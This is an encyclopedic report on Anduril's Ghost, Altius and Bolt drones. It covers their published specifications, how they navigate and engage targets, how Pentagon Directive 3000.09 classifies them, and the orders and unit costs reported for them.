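# Anduril's Ghost, Altius and Bolt drones

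## Origins and design of Ghost, Altius and Bolt

Anduril Industries, an American defence company, makes three families of small autonomous aircraft. Ghost is an electric helicopter for reconnaissance. Altius is a winged drone launched from a tube, and Bolt is a four-rotor drone that fits in a backpack. Altius and Bolt also come in armed versions. Palmer Luckey, the creator of the Oculus virtual-reality headset, started Anduril in 2017 with Brian Schimpf, Trae Stephens, Matt Grimm and Joe Chen. They wanted to pair fairly cheap hardware with sophisticated software. Schimpf is the chief executive. Investors valued the company at $61 billion in May 2026.

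All three families run on Lattice, Anduril's software for combining sensor data and for commanding and coordinating its machines. Vertical's *Ghost over the battlefield* lists Ghost drones, satellites, Anduril's Sentry surveillance towers and a wide-area infrared sensor among the inputs that Lattice combines into one live picture of an area. Some of the software runs on the aircraft, so a drone can keep working when it loses its radio link. The US Army is also building its NGC2 command network on Lattice, and in October 2026 gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend that network, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*.

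A loitering munition is an armed drone that can circle while its operator looks for a target, and that destroys itself when it strikes. A launched effect is the US Army's term for a small drone that an aircraft or vehicle releases to scout, jam, relay signals or strike. An attritable drone is one cheap enough that commanders can accept losing it. Payload is whatever the aircraft carries to do its job, such as a camera, jammer or warhead, and endurance is how long it can stay in the air. Most published figures for Ghost, Altius and Bolt come from Anduril, even those printed in trade magazines.

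### Ghost

Armed forces were already flying early versions of Ghost when Anduril launched Ghost 4 in September 2020. Luckey's launch post, *China made the best drones. Now Anduril does*, explains the design. Ghost has one large rotor, whereas most small drones have four or more. A large rotor spreads the aircraft's weight over a wider disc of air, so it needs less power to hover and can turn more slowly and quietly. But the rotor mechanism is harder to build than a quadcopter's, and the flight controls are harder to program. Vertical reports that the hardest part was a small autopilot that could hold a steady hover.

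Ghost 4 is 2.72 m long and 42 cm wide, with a rotor 2.27 m across, according to Airforce Technology. Rails along the top and bottom supply power and data to attached payloads, which Luckey says could include jammers, loudspeakers, satellite links and laser designators. The aircraft takes off vertically and folds into a rifle case. Anduril says one person can ready it for flight in under two minutes without tools.

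Ghost returns after a mission and flies again on a fresh battery. Luckey described to Vertical how two of them could keep a continuous watch. When the first runs low on battery, the operator launches the second, which finds the target and checks that it is the same one. The first then flies home.

Estimates of the Ghost's endurance vary. Luckey claimed over 100 minutes in 2020, with "real mission payloads" aboard, and Aviation Today's *New Ghost 4 sUAS Anduril Offers Endurance Autonomy Teaming Capabilities* (2020) attributed the same figure to the company. He later told Vertical that the aircraft could fly for about two hours on a battery and six and a half on a hydrogen fuel cell. Anduril's product listing now gives the standard Ghost 55 minutes at cruising speed. The payload figures have also changed. Luckey wrote of "dozens of pounds", Vertical reported 5 lb, and the listing gives 10 lb.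 Different batteries and loads could explain some of these differences, but the 2020 endurance claim was explicitly for an aircraft carrying mission payloads, so 55 minutes is the safer figure for planning.

Ghost-X followed in September 2023 and was displayed at DSEI, a London arms fair (Torp-Petersen and Parakala, *DSEI 2023*, 2023). Anduril based the changes on feedback from the British Ministry of Defence and American users. The main change was a stronger propulsion system that could lift a second battery. C4ISRNET's *Anduril announces Ghost-X with more payload capacity, longer flights* (2023) reported a flight time of 75 minutes and a payload doubled to 20 lb. An optional kit extends the radio's range.

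Trade pages list different payloads for Ghost-X. Anduril's own listing gives a payload of 20 lb and a flight time of 75 minutes, which matches the launch announcement. ASDNews' *Ghost-X Selected for US Army's Company Level sUAS* (2024) includes a company description from a year later that gives 25 lb and 90 minutes, and this is a likely source of the confusion. There is no good reason to prefer the higher figures.

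### Altius

Altius began at another company, Area-I, which Nick Alley founded in Georgia in 2009. Its tube-launched drone had no commercial market, so the firm depended on government contracts. Alley once borrowed $10,000 from his parents to pay his staff while he waited for government money, according to Defense News' *Anduril buys tube-launched drone developer Area-I* (2021). By 2021 Area-I was supplying the Army, Air Force, Navy, Special Operations Command and NASA. Alley wanted investment but did not want to sell to a large arms maker or a private-equity firm.

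Anduril bought Area-I in April 2021. Schimpf told Defense News that a Reaper, the large American military drone, takes 15 people to operate. He wanted one operator to be in charge of dozens of cheap aircraft instead. He also liked the idea of a cargo plane or helicopter sending a small drone ahead into airspace too dangerous for the crew.

The aircraft travels folded in its tube, and its straight wings and inverted-V tail flip out as it leaves (Parsch, 2024, *Anduril ALTIUS*). The main model, the Altius-600, is about a metre long with a wingspan of 2.54 m. Area-I also offered an Altius-500, half the size, and an 80 lb Altius-900 with a listed endurance of more than 15 hours, according to Airforce Technology. Parsch found that Anduril was actively marketing only the 600 of these three in 2024.

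An Altius can launch from almost any platform fitted with a launch tube. The U.S. Army's *CCDC Aviation, Missile Center highlights forward-launched UAS technology* describes launches from a helicopter and a moving ground vehicle in Arizona in March 2020. Crews have since launched it from an AC-130 gunship and larger drones. Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones* lists the options for its interchangeable nose: reconnaissance sensors, radio decoys, signals-intelligence receivers, communications relays, electronic warfare equipment (for jamming or deceiving an enemy's radio links and satellite navigation) and warheads.

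An Altius's nose determines whether it is a reconnaissance version, which can be recovered, or an armed version, which makes a one-way flight. The reconnaissance version can land on its belly on flat ground, but this risks damage. FlightGlobal (2020) reported that the Army tried a gentler method that year. The Altius flies into cables hanging from a hovering quadcopter, hooks on its wings catch them, and it slides down to the ground. The Army did this more than 25 times and estimated that it had avoided $2 million to $3 million in potential damage.

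On 28 September 2022, researchers from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration dropped a 27 lb Altius-600 from a research aircraft into Hurricane Ian (NOAA, 2022). The drone located the centre of the eye from 4,500 feet, then descended to 3,000 feet to measure temperature, pressure and moisture. The crew then sent it into the eyewall, the ring of strongest wind, where it circled at several heights, once descending to 200 feet. It recorded winds of about 215 mph.

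The mission lasted two hours according to NOAA's article, but Cione, Wadler and colleagues (2024) report 102 minutes in *Record-Setting Observations Collected by a Small Uncrewed Aircraft System*. Even at 102 minutes, it was the longest of the 14 small-drone flights NOAA had made into hurricanes since 2014. The flight is good evidence that the airframe holds together in extreme turbulence, but it was too short to test the four-hour endurance in the Altius-600's specification.

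Area-I and Anduril announced a larger model, the Altius-700, in November 2021, after less than 12 months of development. Air Recognition's *Area-I unveils the ALTIUS 700 Air Launched Effects* said it had "300 percent more payload" than the 600 and could fly for up to five hours. Mönch's *Area-I Launches Enhanced ALTIUS Loitering Munition/UAV* said the payload had tripled. The 600 carries 7 lb, so the first description implies 28 lb and the second 21 lb. Army test flights of the 700 have included landing and recovery, according to Shephard Media's *Altius 700 air-launched UAV completes first successful flight demonstration*.

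In October 2022, Anduril introduced the Altius 600M and 700M, loitering munitions adapted from its Altius 600 and 700 drones. Anduril's Chris Brose told Breaking Defense (2022) that they would have twice the range and endurance of the best competitor. The company did not disclose a range for either at the time, so outsiders could not check the claim.

### Trading range for payload

Figures published in 2024 show how much a heavy warhead reduces the Altius's range. The War Zone's *Our First Look At The ALTIUS-700M Loitering Munition Obliterating A Target* (2024) lists a range of up to 276 miles and a flight time of up to four hours for the Altius-600, compared with up to 100 miles and 75 minutes for the 700M. The 600 carries about 7 lb and the 700M about 33 lb, which Anduril compares to the warhead of a Hellfire anti-tank missile. The 700M therefore carries nearly five times the load, but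 its maximum range is 64 percent shorter and its maximum flight time 69 percent shorter.

Weight explains most of the difference between the Altius 600 and the 700M. A fully loaded 600 weighs 27 lb, including a 7 lb payload, which leaves 20 lb for the airframe, propulsion and energy supply. A 700M weighs up to 65 lb, according to The War Zone's *Our First Look At An ALTIUS-600M Loitering Munition Detonating*. Its 33 lb warhead leaves 32 lb for everything else. The 700M therefore carries almost five times the payload, but the rest of the aircraft weighs only 1.6 times as much. The extra weight requires more lift, which increases drag and energy use, and the warhead takes up weight that could otherwise go to fuel or batteries.

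The smaller munition, the 600M, has practically the same range as the unarmed 600 because its payload of 3 to 7 lb weighs no more than the sensors it replaces. Janes gives the 600M's range as 440 km (273 miles).

Published ranges for the Altius 700 run from 100 to 310 miles, mainly because writers have confused the unarmed 700 with the armed 700M. The War Zone's article on the 600M gave the 700M a range of 310 miles, but its 2024 article gives 310 miles for the unarmed 700 and 100 miles for the 700M. The 100-mile figure is also in Anduril's 2024 release, which Defence Industry Europe's *ALTIUS-700M hits all targets in successful test of largest loitering munition* carried.

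The Army has since given a range in between. Its product manager, Lieutenant Colonel Jim Lawson, said in May 2026 that the armed 700M can fly about 290 km (180 miles), according to *US Army to fire armed LRPM from BlackHawk for Project Convergence* (Roaten, 2026). That is 80 percent more than the 100 miles Anduril gave two years earlier. The director of an exercise in Morocco that month lent the new figure some support, saying that one of the munitions had flown a loitering pattern of 250 km (155 miles). Roaten gives no warhead weight for either distance. The Army's version may carry less than the full 33 lb, or Anduril may have improved the aircraft. So far, 100 miles is the only range given for the full warhead weight.

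### Bolt

Anduril unveiled Bolt on 10 October 2024. It is a quadcopter partly descended from Anvil, an earlier Anduril drone that rams other drones in mid-air. Brose told Breaking Defense (2024) that customers had already tested and used Bolt. The Marine Corps was then evaluating the armed version for Organic Precision Fires-Light, its programme to give infantry a portable loitering munition. It has since ordered that version.

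The basic Bolt is for surveillance and for search and rescue. It weighs 12.1 lb, flies for more than 45 minutes and reaches about 60 mph, according to Aviation Today (2024). It needs no launcher. A soldier can unpack it and have it in the air in under five minutes, and can change the battery without tools. One camera unit provides both daylight and infrared images.

Bolt-M adds a warhead of up to 3 lb, which brings the weight to between 13 and 15 lb and cuts the flight time to a little over 40 minutes. Soldiers can swap between anti-personnel and anti-materiel warheads. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril Unveils Bolt ISR Drone and Loitering Munition*, 3 lb is adequate against infantry and light vehicles, but improvised attack drones in the war in Ukraine commonly carry anti-tank warheads of 4 to 6 lb. Parsch (2026), in *Anduril Bolt*, also lists an anti-armour warhead as an option.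 A warhead of that weight is unlikely to penetrate a modern tank's frontal armour, but a diving drone can hit the thinner armour on top.

Bolt's two rivals in the Marine programme were lighter and had shorter flight times. Inside Unmanned Systems listed Teledyne FLIR's Rogue 1 at 10 lb with a flight time of 30 minutes, and AeroVironment's Switchblade 300 at 3.7 lb with a little over 20 minutes.

Unlike an armed Altius, a Bolt-M can fly back if the operator calls off the attack. An electronic safety device disarms the warhead, and the soldier can pack up the drone for later use, according to the company release in Joint Forces News' *Anduril Unveils Bolt and Bolt-M AAV Family* (2024).

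### The figures compared

| Aircraft | Weight | Payload | Range | Endurance | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 37 lb | 10 lb | 7.5 miles | 55 min | Anduril, undated |
| Ghost-X | 55 lb | 20 lb | 15.5 miles | 75 min | Anduril, undated |
| Altius-600 | 27 lb | up to 7 lb | 276 miles | 4 h | Weight and payload: Parsch, August 2024. Range and endurance: The War Zone, March 2024 |
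| Altius-600M | 20–27 lb | 3–7 lb | 273 miles | – | Weight and payload: The War Zone, March 2024. Range: Janes, 2025 |
| Altius-700 | – | – | 310 miles | over 2 h | The War Zone, March 2024 |
| Altius-700M, Anduril's figures | up to 65 lb | up to 33 lb | 100 miles | 75 min | Weight: The War Zone, undated. Rest: Defence Industry Europe, 2024 |
| Altius-700M, Army's figure | – | – | about 180 miles | – | Roaten, May 2026 |
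| Bolt | 12.1 lb | camera | over 12 miles | over 45 min | Aviation Today, October 2024 |
| Bolt-M | 13–15 lb | up to 3 lb | over 12 miles | over 40 min | Aviation Today, October 2024 |

The range column mixes two measures. An Altius-600 that covers 276 miles in four hours averages 69 mph, a believable speed for a small winged drone, so its listed range is probably the total distance it can fly. The same calculation gives Ghost-X an average of only about 12 mph, and a Bolt flying at 60 mph would cover its listed 12 miles in 12 minutes, with most of its battery left. For those two, range most likely means how far from the operator the aircraft can work, and the radio link may set that limit before the battery does. An Altius also has a limit on how far away it can work. Over Hurricane Ian, the research aircraft kept contact with its drone out to 135 nautical miles (155 miles), a record for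 NOAA's small drones and a little over half of the Altius-600's listed range.

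## How the drones navigate, find targets and attack

A small military drone normally uses radio signals from navigation satellites to work out its position, and a radio link to exchange orders and video with its operator. An enemy can jam both, so Anduril puts enough software on the aircraft for it to keep operating without them, at least for a while. The company has described this software in more detail for Bolt-M than for Ghost or Altius.

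### Holding a course

A Bolt operator sets waypoints on a touchscreen, and the software flies the drone between them. The operator can change the route in flight but does not have to steer, according to *Bolt-M Aims To Make Kamikaze Drone Attacks More User Friendly, Effective* in TWZ (formerly The War Zone). By contrast, the cheap attack drones common in Ukraine are mostly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by hand through a video feed for the whole flight.

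A jammer drowns out faint GPS satellite signals with noise, while a spoofer transmits false ones that make the drone miscalculate its position. Aviation Today reported that Bolt offers waypoint navigation and manual control without GPS, but Anduril did not explain how. Without GPS, drones often navigate by using motion sensors, whose errors build up over time, or by matching the camera's view of the ground to stored images, which works poorly over water or unbroken snow. The method affects how far a drone can fly before it loses track of its position.

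The radio link can also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a hill between the drone and its operator. In TWZ's *Inside Anduril’s Bolt-M Kamikaze Drone Program* (2026), Dan Leighton, who runs the part of Anduril that makes Bolt-M, named three remedies: a fibre-optic cable between drone and operator, radio relays, and more autonomy. He would not say which of the first two Bolt has. He favours autonomy, partly because a cable gives the operator one more thing to handle. He also said users can push Bolt's range to 30 or 40 km if they have to, which is further evidence that the battery does not set the listed limit.

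No defence against jamming lasts long. Leighton's team watches for drops in the drones' effectiveness and develops fixes, mostly in software, though some need new hardware. He said his most common problem is getting customers to adopt the fixes as quickly as Anduril develops them.

### Finding and following an object

An operator can draw a box on a map and send a Bolt to circle inside it. Software on the drone picks out basic objects, such as people and vehicles, in the camera images. It can also flag objects it cannot classify, and the operator can mark an unknown object for a closer look. Chris Brose, Anduril's strategy chief, gave this account to reporters in October 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Marines to get new Bolt kamikaze drones from Anduril*.

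The software detects a vehicle by matching part of an image to a category it has learned, but to track one it only has to find the same object again in each new image. Anduril calls Bolt's tracking "target-agnostic", which presumably means that the drone can follow whatever the operator marks, even if the software has no category for it. If so, the drone can strike an object that its software has not identified, and the operator is responsible for knowing what it is.

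The categories Brose mentioned are also broad. Telling a person from a vehicle is much easier than telling a soldier from a civilian, which he did not claim Bolt can do. Leighton says the video is sharp enough for him to recognise colleagues' faces when the drone is fairly near. Anduril has not said how often the software misses or mislabels objects, or how much smoke, camouflage or bad weather affects it.

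### A Bolt-M engagement from launch to impact

Leighton described a scenario that a Marine had put to Anduril. A squad hears that a vehicle about five kilometres away is coming towards it. The vehicle has just turned off the road into cover, so nobody can see which way it will come.

A Marine takes a Bolt-M out of a backpack and snaps on a warhead. The drone detects the warhead type and adjusts its flight settings. The Marine marks an area to search and launches the drone. It flies there by itself, covering five kilometres in about three minutes at 60 mph, then uses its infrared camera to search for a vehicle's heat. Leighton said that in a forest test at about this distance, a Bolt found a moving vehicle and tracked it the whole way.

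The Marine then designates the target, meaning the object the drone is to attack, by drawing a box around the vehicle on the screen. The drone follows the vehicle. The Marine can mark a more urgent threat instead if one appears, and can set how far back the drone stays so that the people in the vehicle neither see nor hear it. In its release, carried as *Anduril Unveils Bolt & Bolt-M Drones*, Anduril claims that the drone keeps following a target that moves and passes behind obstacles. The release gives no limit on how long the target can be out of sight, and Anduril has not explained how the software checks that a vehicle emerging from trees is the same one it was following.

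The Marine then chooses the direction of attack, such as from directly above, and how the warhead's fuze should work, and finally gives the order to strike. *Anduril Unveils Bolt & Bolt-M* (2024), a company release carried by ASDNews, lists four human decisions: "where to look, what to follow, how to engage, and when to strike".

After that order, the drone can finish the attack alone. Its camera and guidance software keep it pointed at the target until an optical sensor in the fuze detects that it is close enough to detonate. This is useful because the link often fails during the final dive, when trees and buildings can block the signal and the short-range jammers that many vehicles carry can disrupt it. TWZ notes that AeroVironment's Switchblade, in production for well over a decade, can also fly itself to a target that a person has designated.

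The Marine can call off the attack and bring the drone back until the order to strike. Leighton gave the examples of a vehicle that proves to be civilian or turns away. TWZ wrote that the operator can intervene at least until the attack order is final, but Anduril has not said publicly whether an operator with a working link can stop a dive after that. If jamming has cut the link, no command to stop can reach the drone.

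This matters more the longer the final run lasts. At 60 mph, a Bolt-M covers a kilometre in about 37 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to walk 50 metres. An operator who ordered a strike on an isolated vehicle from that distance could not be sure it would still be isolated at impact.

It is harder to tell what happens if the link fails earlier. Inside Unmanned Systems described the box on the screen as an instruction to follow and potentially attack an object, and said the drone can carry out this instruction after losing contact. This may mean only that the drone keeps following the object until the link returns, or it may mean that an operator can authorise the strike in advance and leave the timing to the drone. In the second case, many minutes instead of seconds could pass between the last human decision and the explosion. Anduril's public descriptions fit either reading.

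### Several drones together

Anduril says one operator can control several Altius-700Ms at once, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Loitering munitions hit targets in live fire testing in Utah* (2024). The company also says the smaller 600M-V has demonstrated coordinated strikes and target recognition. Neither claim includes the number of drones, a description of the test or any mention of jamming.

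Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, used a search for ships to explain how he wants such a team to work. He was speaking to David George of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anduril, in *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (George and Schimpf, 2025). The operator gives the drones an area and tells them what to look for. The drones plan their own routes, run target-recognition software and send back only what is relevant. If the enemy shoots some down, the rest spread out to cover the gap. This depends on the drones exchanging data. If jamming separated them, two might search the same water or attack the same ship, and Schimpf did not explain how the software would deal with that.

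Anduril has also shown different drone models working together. In a video it posted in January 2026, a Ghost-X found a test target in darkness, a Bolt-M struck it, and the Ghost-X checked the damage. Leighton told TWZ that Bolts can already carry out "multi-asset maneuvers" together, but gave no details.

The Army's use of the armed Altius has been more cautious. At the Morocco exercise in May 2026, staff from the Army's programme office launched the munitions, then handed control to soldiers for the final phase, Roaten reported. Anduril designed the aircraft, but the Army owns the control interface, so it has a large say in what its operators see and which steps they must approve.

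Anduril's most ambitious public claim concerns Project Convergence, a series of US Army technology experiments. On 31 August 2026 the company posted footage of a Black Hawk helicopter launching an Altius-700 with a rocket booster. In the post, which the Dutch blog GeenStijl reproduced in *Anduril lanceert Altius-700 'loitering drone' met bereik van 460 kilometer* (2026), Anduril said a "hunter-killer team" of Altius-700s autonomously found the target, passed data across the formation and struck.

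A video like this is good evidence that an Altius can launch from a Black Hawk and fly. If it includes the impact, it is also evidence that a drone hit something. But the footage would look the same whether the drone's software found the target or a person entered the coordinates. A short film chosen by the manufacturer also can't show how many attempts failed, whether anyone was jamming the drones, or who approved the strike. "Autonomously" in Anduril's post could refer to the search alone or to everything from the search through the explosion.

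Who operated the drones is uncertain too. Anduril credited a Black Hawk crew, but in May the Army's product manager told Roaten that the plan was for only the pilot, contractors and programme staff to take part in the live firing, because of the risks of new technology. If the Army kept to that plan, the demonstration provides little evidence of how ordinary soldiers would manage.

### "Autonomous" under Directive 3000.09

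Countries have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US Defense Department's own definition, in Directive 3000.09, depends on who selects the target.

The current public text of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a supervisor can step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

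The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. "Fire and forget" missiles can also count as semi-autonomous, so a weapon is not autonomous merely because nobody can recall it.

By this test, a Bolt-M used as Anduril describes is semi-autonomous, because the operator marks the particular vehicle. The operator also decides when to fire, although the directive would allow software to make that decision. If an operator could tell the same drone to attack any vehicle that entered an area, it would be an autonomous weapon in that mode. The Altius teams are harder to classify. The team at Project Convergence was semi-autonomous if a person approved the target, but not if the drones went from search to strike on their own.

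The word "intended" in the definition is open to interpretation. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. New orders could remove the human decision from the use of such a weapon without any change to the weapon itself.

The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, so it does not apply to Ghost, the basic Bolt or the reconnaissance Altius. But a Ghost-X that finds a target for a Bolt-M has a part in the attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that connects such steps as a weapon system in its own right.

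Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, although the Defense Department is supposed to document why. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. Pentagon officials have repeatedly refused to say which weapons have been reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

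For both classes, the central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected a US Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who made this mistake in 2021. The 2023 revision did not add such a requirement. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Bolt-M attacks therefore involve human decisions because Anduril and its customers have set up the weapon that way, and the directive would allow a version without them if it passed the review.

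Under the directive, a weapon that has lost contact may complete its attack only within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot do so, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. A Bolt-M without a link cannot get instructions, so it would have to break off. Anduril has not publicly described how the drone would do this.

The 2023 text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of military AI, but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. It also orders a classified annex, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

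The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles, which include being able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But in October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

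### How much the operator really decides

Klare (2024) wrote in *U.S. to Supply Taiwan With Attack Drones*, for the Arms Control Association, that the Altius-600M-V and Switchblade 300 use AI to find and attack targets "with minimal human oversight". Anduril emphasizes the human role. Leighton says its drones always leave a human in the loop for the critical choices, and Schimpf says the commander who employs a weapon is accountable for its effects.

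The two descriptions differ less than they seem to. A Bolt-M operator makes only a few decisions, which could fairly be called minimal oversight, but those decisions include what to attack and when. Klare's phrase fits better when one person directs several Altius drones, though he does not describe how an operator approves a strike.

A more serious objection is that a person can approve a target without really judging it. People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its suggestions, which psychologists call automation bias. An operator who sees a box around a shape and the label "vehicle" may look for reasons to agree. The approval could become a formality when the operator is under fire and has seconds to choose, yet the operator would still be blamed for a mistake.

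Anduril replies that automation improves judgment. A pilot who is busy steering has little attention left for the target. Leighton argues that if the software does the flying, the operator can spend the time "interrogating the target", which makes mistakes and unintended damage less likely. Schimpf argues that software that sorts through masses of sensor data likewise leaves commanders more time to think about what the data means. He calls it unethical not to use the technology.

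The reply is plausible for one Marine with one Bolt-M, who may have half an hour to watch a vehicle before deciding. But Robertson (2024) reported in *Anduril debuts Bolt, loitering munition on contract with Marine Corps* that Anduril also promotes the drone as letting troops do other things while it flies. Those tasks would take attention away from the target. The problem grows with several drones. An operator in charge of 12 Altius-700Ms, each with 75 minutes in the air, would average about six minutes on each, including the time it takes them to reach the area.

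Testers could settle much of this by showing operators a mixture of real and false targets, varying the number of drones and the time pressure, and counting how many false targets the operators approve. Neither Anduril nor the Pentagon has published such results for these drones.

Anduril treats the current division of work between people and drones as provisional. In the interview with George, Schimpf described an operation in which drones search an airfield, find threats and prompt a person to decide whether to engage. He said the extent of any further automation is a policy question to work out with the military. He wants to start with simple, predictable functions, add more as trust grows, and avoid design choices now that would rule out more advanced autonomy later.

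## Who has bought the drones, and what Replicator did with them

The US Marine Corps bought more than 600 Bolt-Ms for $23.9 million, the largest order by number of drones for any of the three families, among orders with public quantities. Taiwan's contract for 291 Altius munitions is worth about $110 million. Other buyers include the US Army, the Air Force, Special Operations Command and Britain, which bought Altius munitions for Ukraine.

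Many of the sums in contract announcements are ceilings, the most a buyer may spend, and the buyer can spend far less. In March 2026 the U.S. Army (2026) combined its purchases of Anduril's commercial products in a single contract, which Breaking Defense (2026) reported was worth up to $20 billion over ten years. The first order was for $87 million of Lattice software to run counter-drone defences. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, said people had sent messages about the company making $20 billion, when there was "no money attached".

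### Ghost-X orders

On 11 September 2024 the Army chose two reconnaissance drones, Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100, for its infantry companies. The first batch of both models cost $14.417 million in total, according to the U.S. Army (2024), which did not say how many of each it was buying. The drones are to replace the Raven, an older AeroVironment model, for scouting up to 10 km from the launch site, Rosenberg reported in *US DoD announces new round of Replicator unmanned aerial vehicle selections*. The Army chose them within five months of asking companies what they could offer.

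A second order followed on 7 April 2026. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Awards $16.8M for New Ghost-X ISR Drones with HD45LP Sensors* (2026) describes a fixed-price order worth $16.788 million for Ghost-Xs fitted with a stabilised day-and-night camera from Trillium. The order named the Ghost-X, so it is unsurprising that Anduril was the only bidder. The number of drones is not public for either order, so neither can be used to work out the price of a Ghost-X.

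### Bolt-M orders

The Marine Corps started Organic Precision Fires-Light (OPF-L) with three suppliers. In April 2024 it gave AeroVironment, Anduril and Teledyne FLIR places on a contract that could run for eight years, with a combined ceiling of $249 million, Edwards (2024) reported. Anduril's first order was the smallest at $6.5 million, compared with $8.9 million for AeroVironment and $12.1 million for Teledyne, according to Defense Daily.

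Anduril delivered more than 250 Bolt-Ms during 13 months of testing. *On the Frontlines of Precision* (Vander Velde, 2025) reports that the Marines had awarded production contracts to Anduril and Teledyne by mid-December 2025, and mentions none for AeroVironment. Two infantry battalions were to receive the new weapons in early 2026 for training and operational testing, before other infantry units received them.

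Under its $23.9 million contract, Anduril promised to deliver more than 600 systems between February 2026 and April 2027, according to a company release carried by ASDNews, *Anduril Awarded $23.9M Contract for USMC Organic Precision Fires-Light Program*. That is about 40 a month, and the company said it could already build more than 100 a month. It planned to reach a steady 175 a month across all Bolt versions during 2026. It had also delivered more than 300 Bolts to another customer within five months of signing a contract, but did not disclose the customer or the price.

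### Altius orders

Taiwan is the largest confirmed foreign customer. On 18 June 2024 the US State Department approved the sale of up to 291 Altius-600M-V munitions for an estimated $300 million, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office in the United States* (2024). Taiwan's defence ministry published a contract notice for NT$3.53 billion that October. Deliveries began in August 2025, and by March 2026 the ministry had told legislators that all 291 had arrived, Taipei Times (2026) reported. The contract had allowed delivery until the end of 2027.

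A much larger sale may follow. In December 2025 the State Department approved the sale of Altius-700M munitions and Altius-600 drones to Taiwan for an estimated $1.1 billion, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's notice (2025). The following month Taiwan disclosed that it planned to buy 1,554 of the 700M and 478 of the reconnaissance 600, but the plans depended on a special defence budget still before the legislature, according to Army Recognition's *Taiwan Discloses Procurement Quantities of ALTIUS 700M and 600ISR Drones* (2026). Such a purchase becomes binding only when the buyer signs a letter of acceptance, and some opposition lawmakers wanted to wait for those letters before passing the budget, Taipei Times (2026) reported in April.

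Britain announced its purchase for Ukraine on 6 March 2025. Jennings reports in *Ukraine conflict* that the £30 million ($38.8 million) package consists of Altius-600Ms and 700Ms with launchers and spare parts. The British government promised delivery "over the coming months" but did not say how many of each it was sending.

American orders for Altius have mostly paid for development and integration. Special Operations Command has a $30.5 million contract for an undisclosed version, with work running to July 2027, according to Shephard Media's *USSOCOM orders undisclosed ALTIUS variant*. A $9 million Pentagon contract pays for launched-effects technology until September 2029, as DefenseMirror reported in *U.S. DoD Awards Contract to Anduril Industries for Launched Effects Technology Development*.

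The Pentagon announced a larger Altius-600 deal in November 2025, worth up to $50 million. The Air Force had awarded it without competition on 21 October, to buy the drones and fit them to various platforms. It initially committed only about $1.7 million, according to the contract database HigherGov.

The Army's main Altius project is the Long-Range Precision Munition, which combines the Altius-700 airframe with a government-designed payload, according to the U.S. Army (2026). The Army put it on a fast track for prototypes in July 2024, according to the U.S. Army's *RESPONSIBLE SPEED*. Nearly two years later, the exercise in Morocco included only the munition's fifth to ninth test launches, Roaten reported.

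| Buyer | Date | Drones | Value | Delivery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army | September 2024 | Ghost-X and C-100, numbers not public | $14.4 million for both | – | U.S. Army |
| US Army | April 2026 | Ghost-X, number not public | $16.8 million | – | Army Recognition |
| US Marine Corps | By December 2025 | More than 600 Bolt-M | $23.9 million | February 2026 to April 2027 (planned) | ASDNews |
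| Unnamed customer | – | More than 300 Bolt | Not public | Within five months of contract | ASDNews |
| Taiwan | October 2024 | 291 Altius-600M-V | NT$3.53 billion | August 2025 to March 2026 | Taipei Times |
| Britain, for Ukraine | March 2025 | Altius-600M and 700M, numbers not public | £30 million | From 2025 (planned) | Jennings |
| US Air Force | October 2025 | Altius-600, number not public | Up to $50 million | Work to October 2028 | HigherGov |

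### What one drone costs

Anduril does not publish prices, so the only way to estimate them is to divide the value of an order by the number of drones. The Marines' order is worth $23.9 million for more than 600 drones, an average of slightly less than $40,000 each.

The $40,000 also covers ground control equipment and accessories, so it is not the price of a Bolt-M alone. If those made up a fifth of the total, the drones would average about $32,000 each. Anduril has not published the split.

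The same division is much less useful for Taiwan's first purchase. The approved $300 million comes to about $1.03 million for each of the 291 munitions, but the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which handles American arms sales to foreign governments, bases such estimates on the largest quantity and value a buyer might want. The agency said in its notice that the real value would be lower. The package also includes dummy drones for training, launchers, trailers, ground control systems, spare parts, and up to two years of help from 17 American officials and contractors.

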